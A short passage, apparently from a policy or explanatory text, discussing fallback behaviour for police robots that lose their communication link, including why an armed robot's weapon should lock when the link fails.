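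The best fallback depends on where the robot is. Backing down a staircase could knock over someone behind the robot, and coming out of a doorway unexpectedly could startle officers with their guns drawn. The commander may therefore prefer the robot to stand still until everyone knows the link has failed. In the station, moving slowly to a waiting place by the wall is usually better than stopping in a crowd, provided the robot can still detect people.

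Permission for an armed robot to keep operating after its link fails should cover movement only. The weapon must lock, even if a supervisor approved its use a minute earlier, because the suspect may have surrendered since then and nobody would be able to see it.
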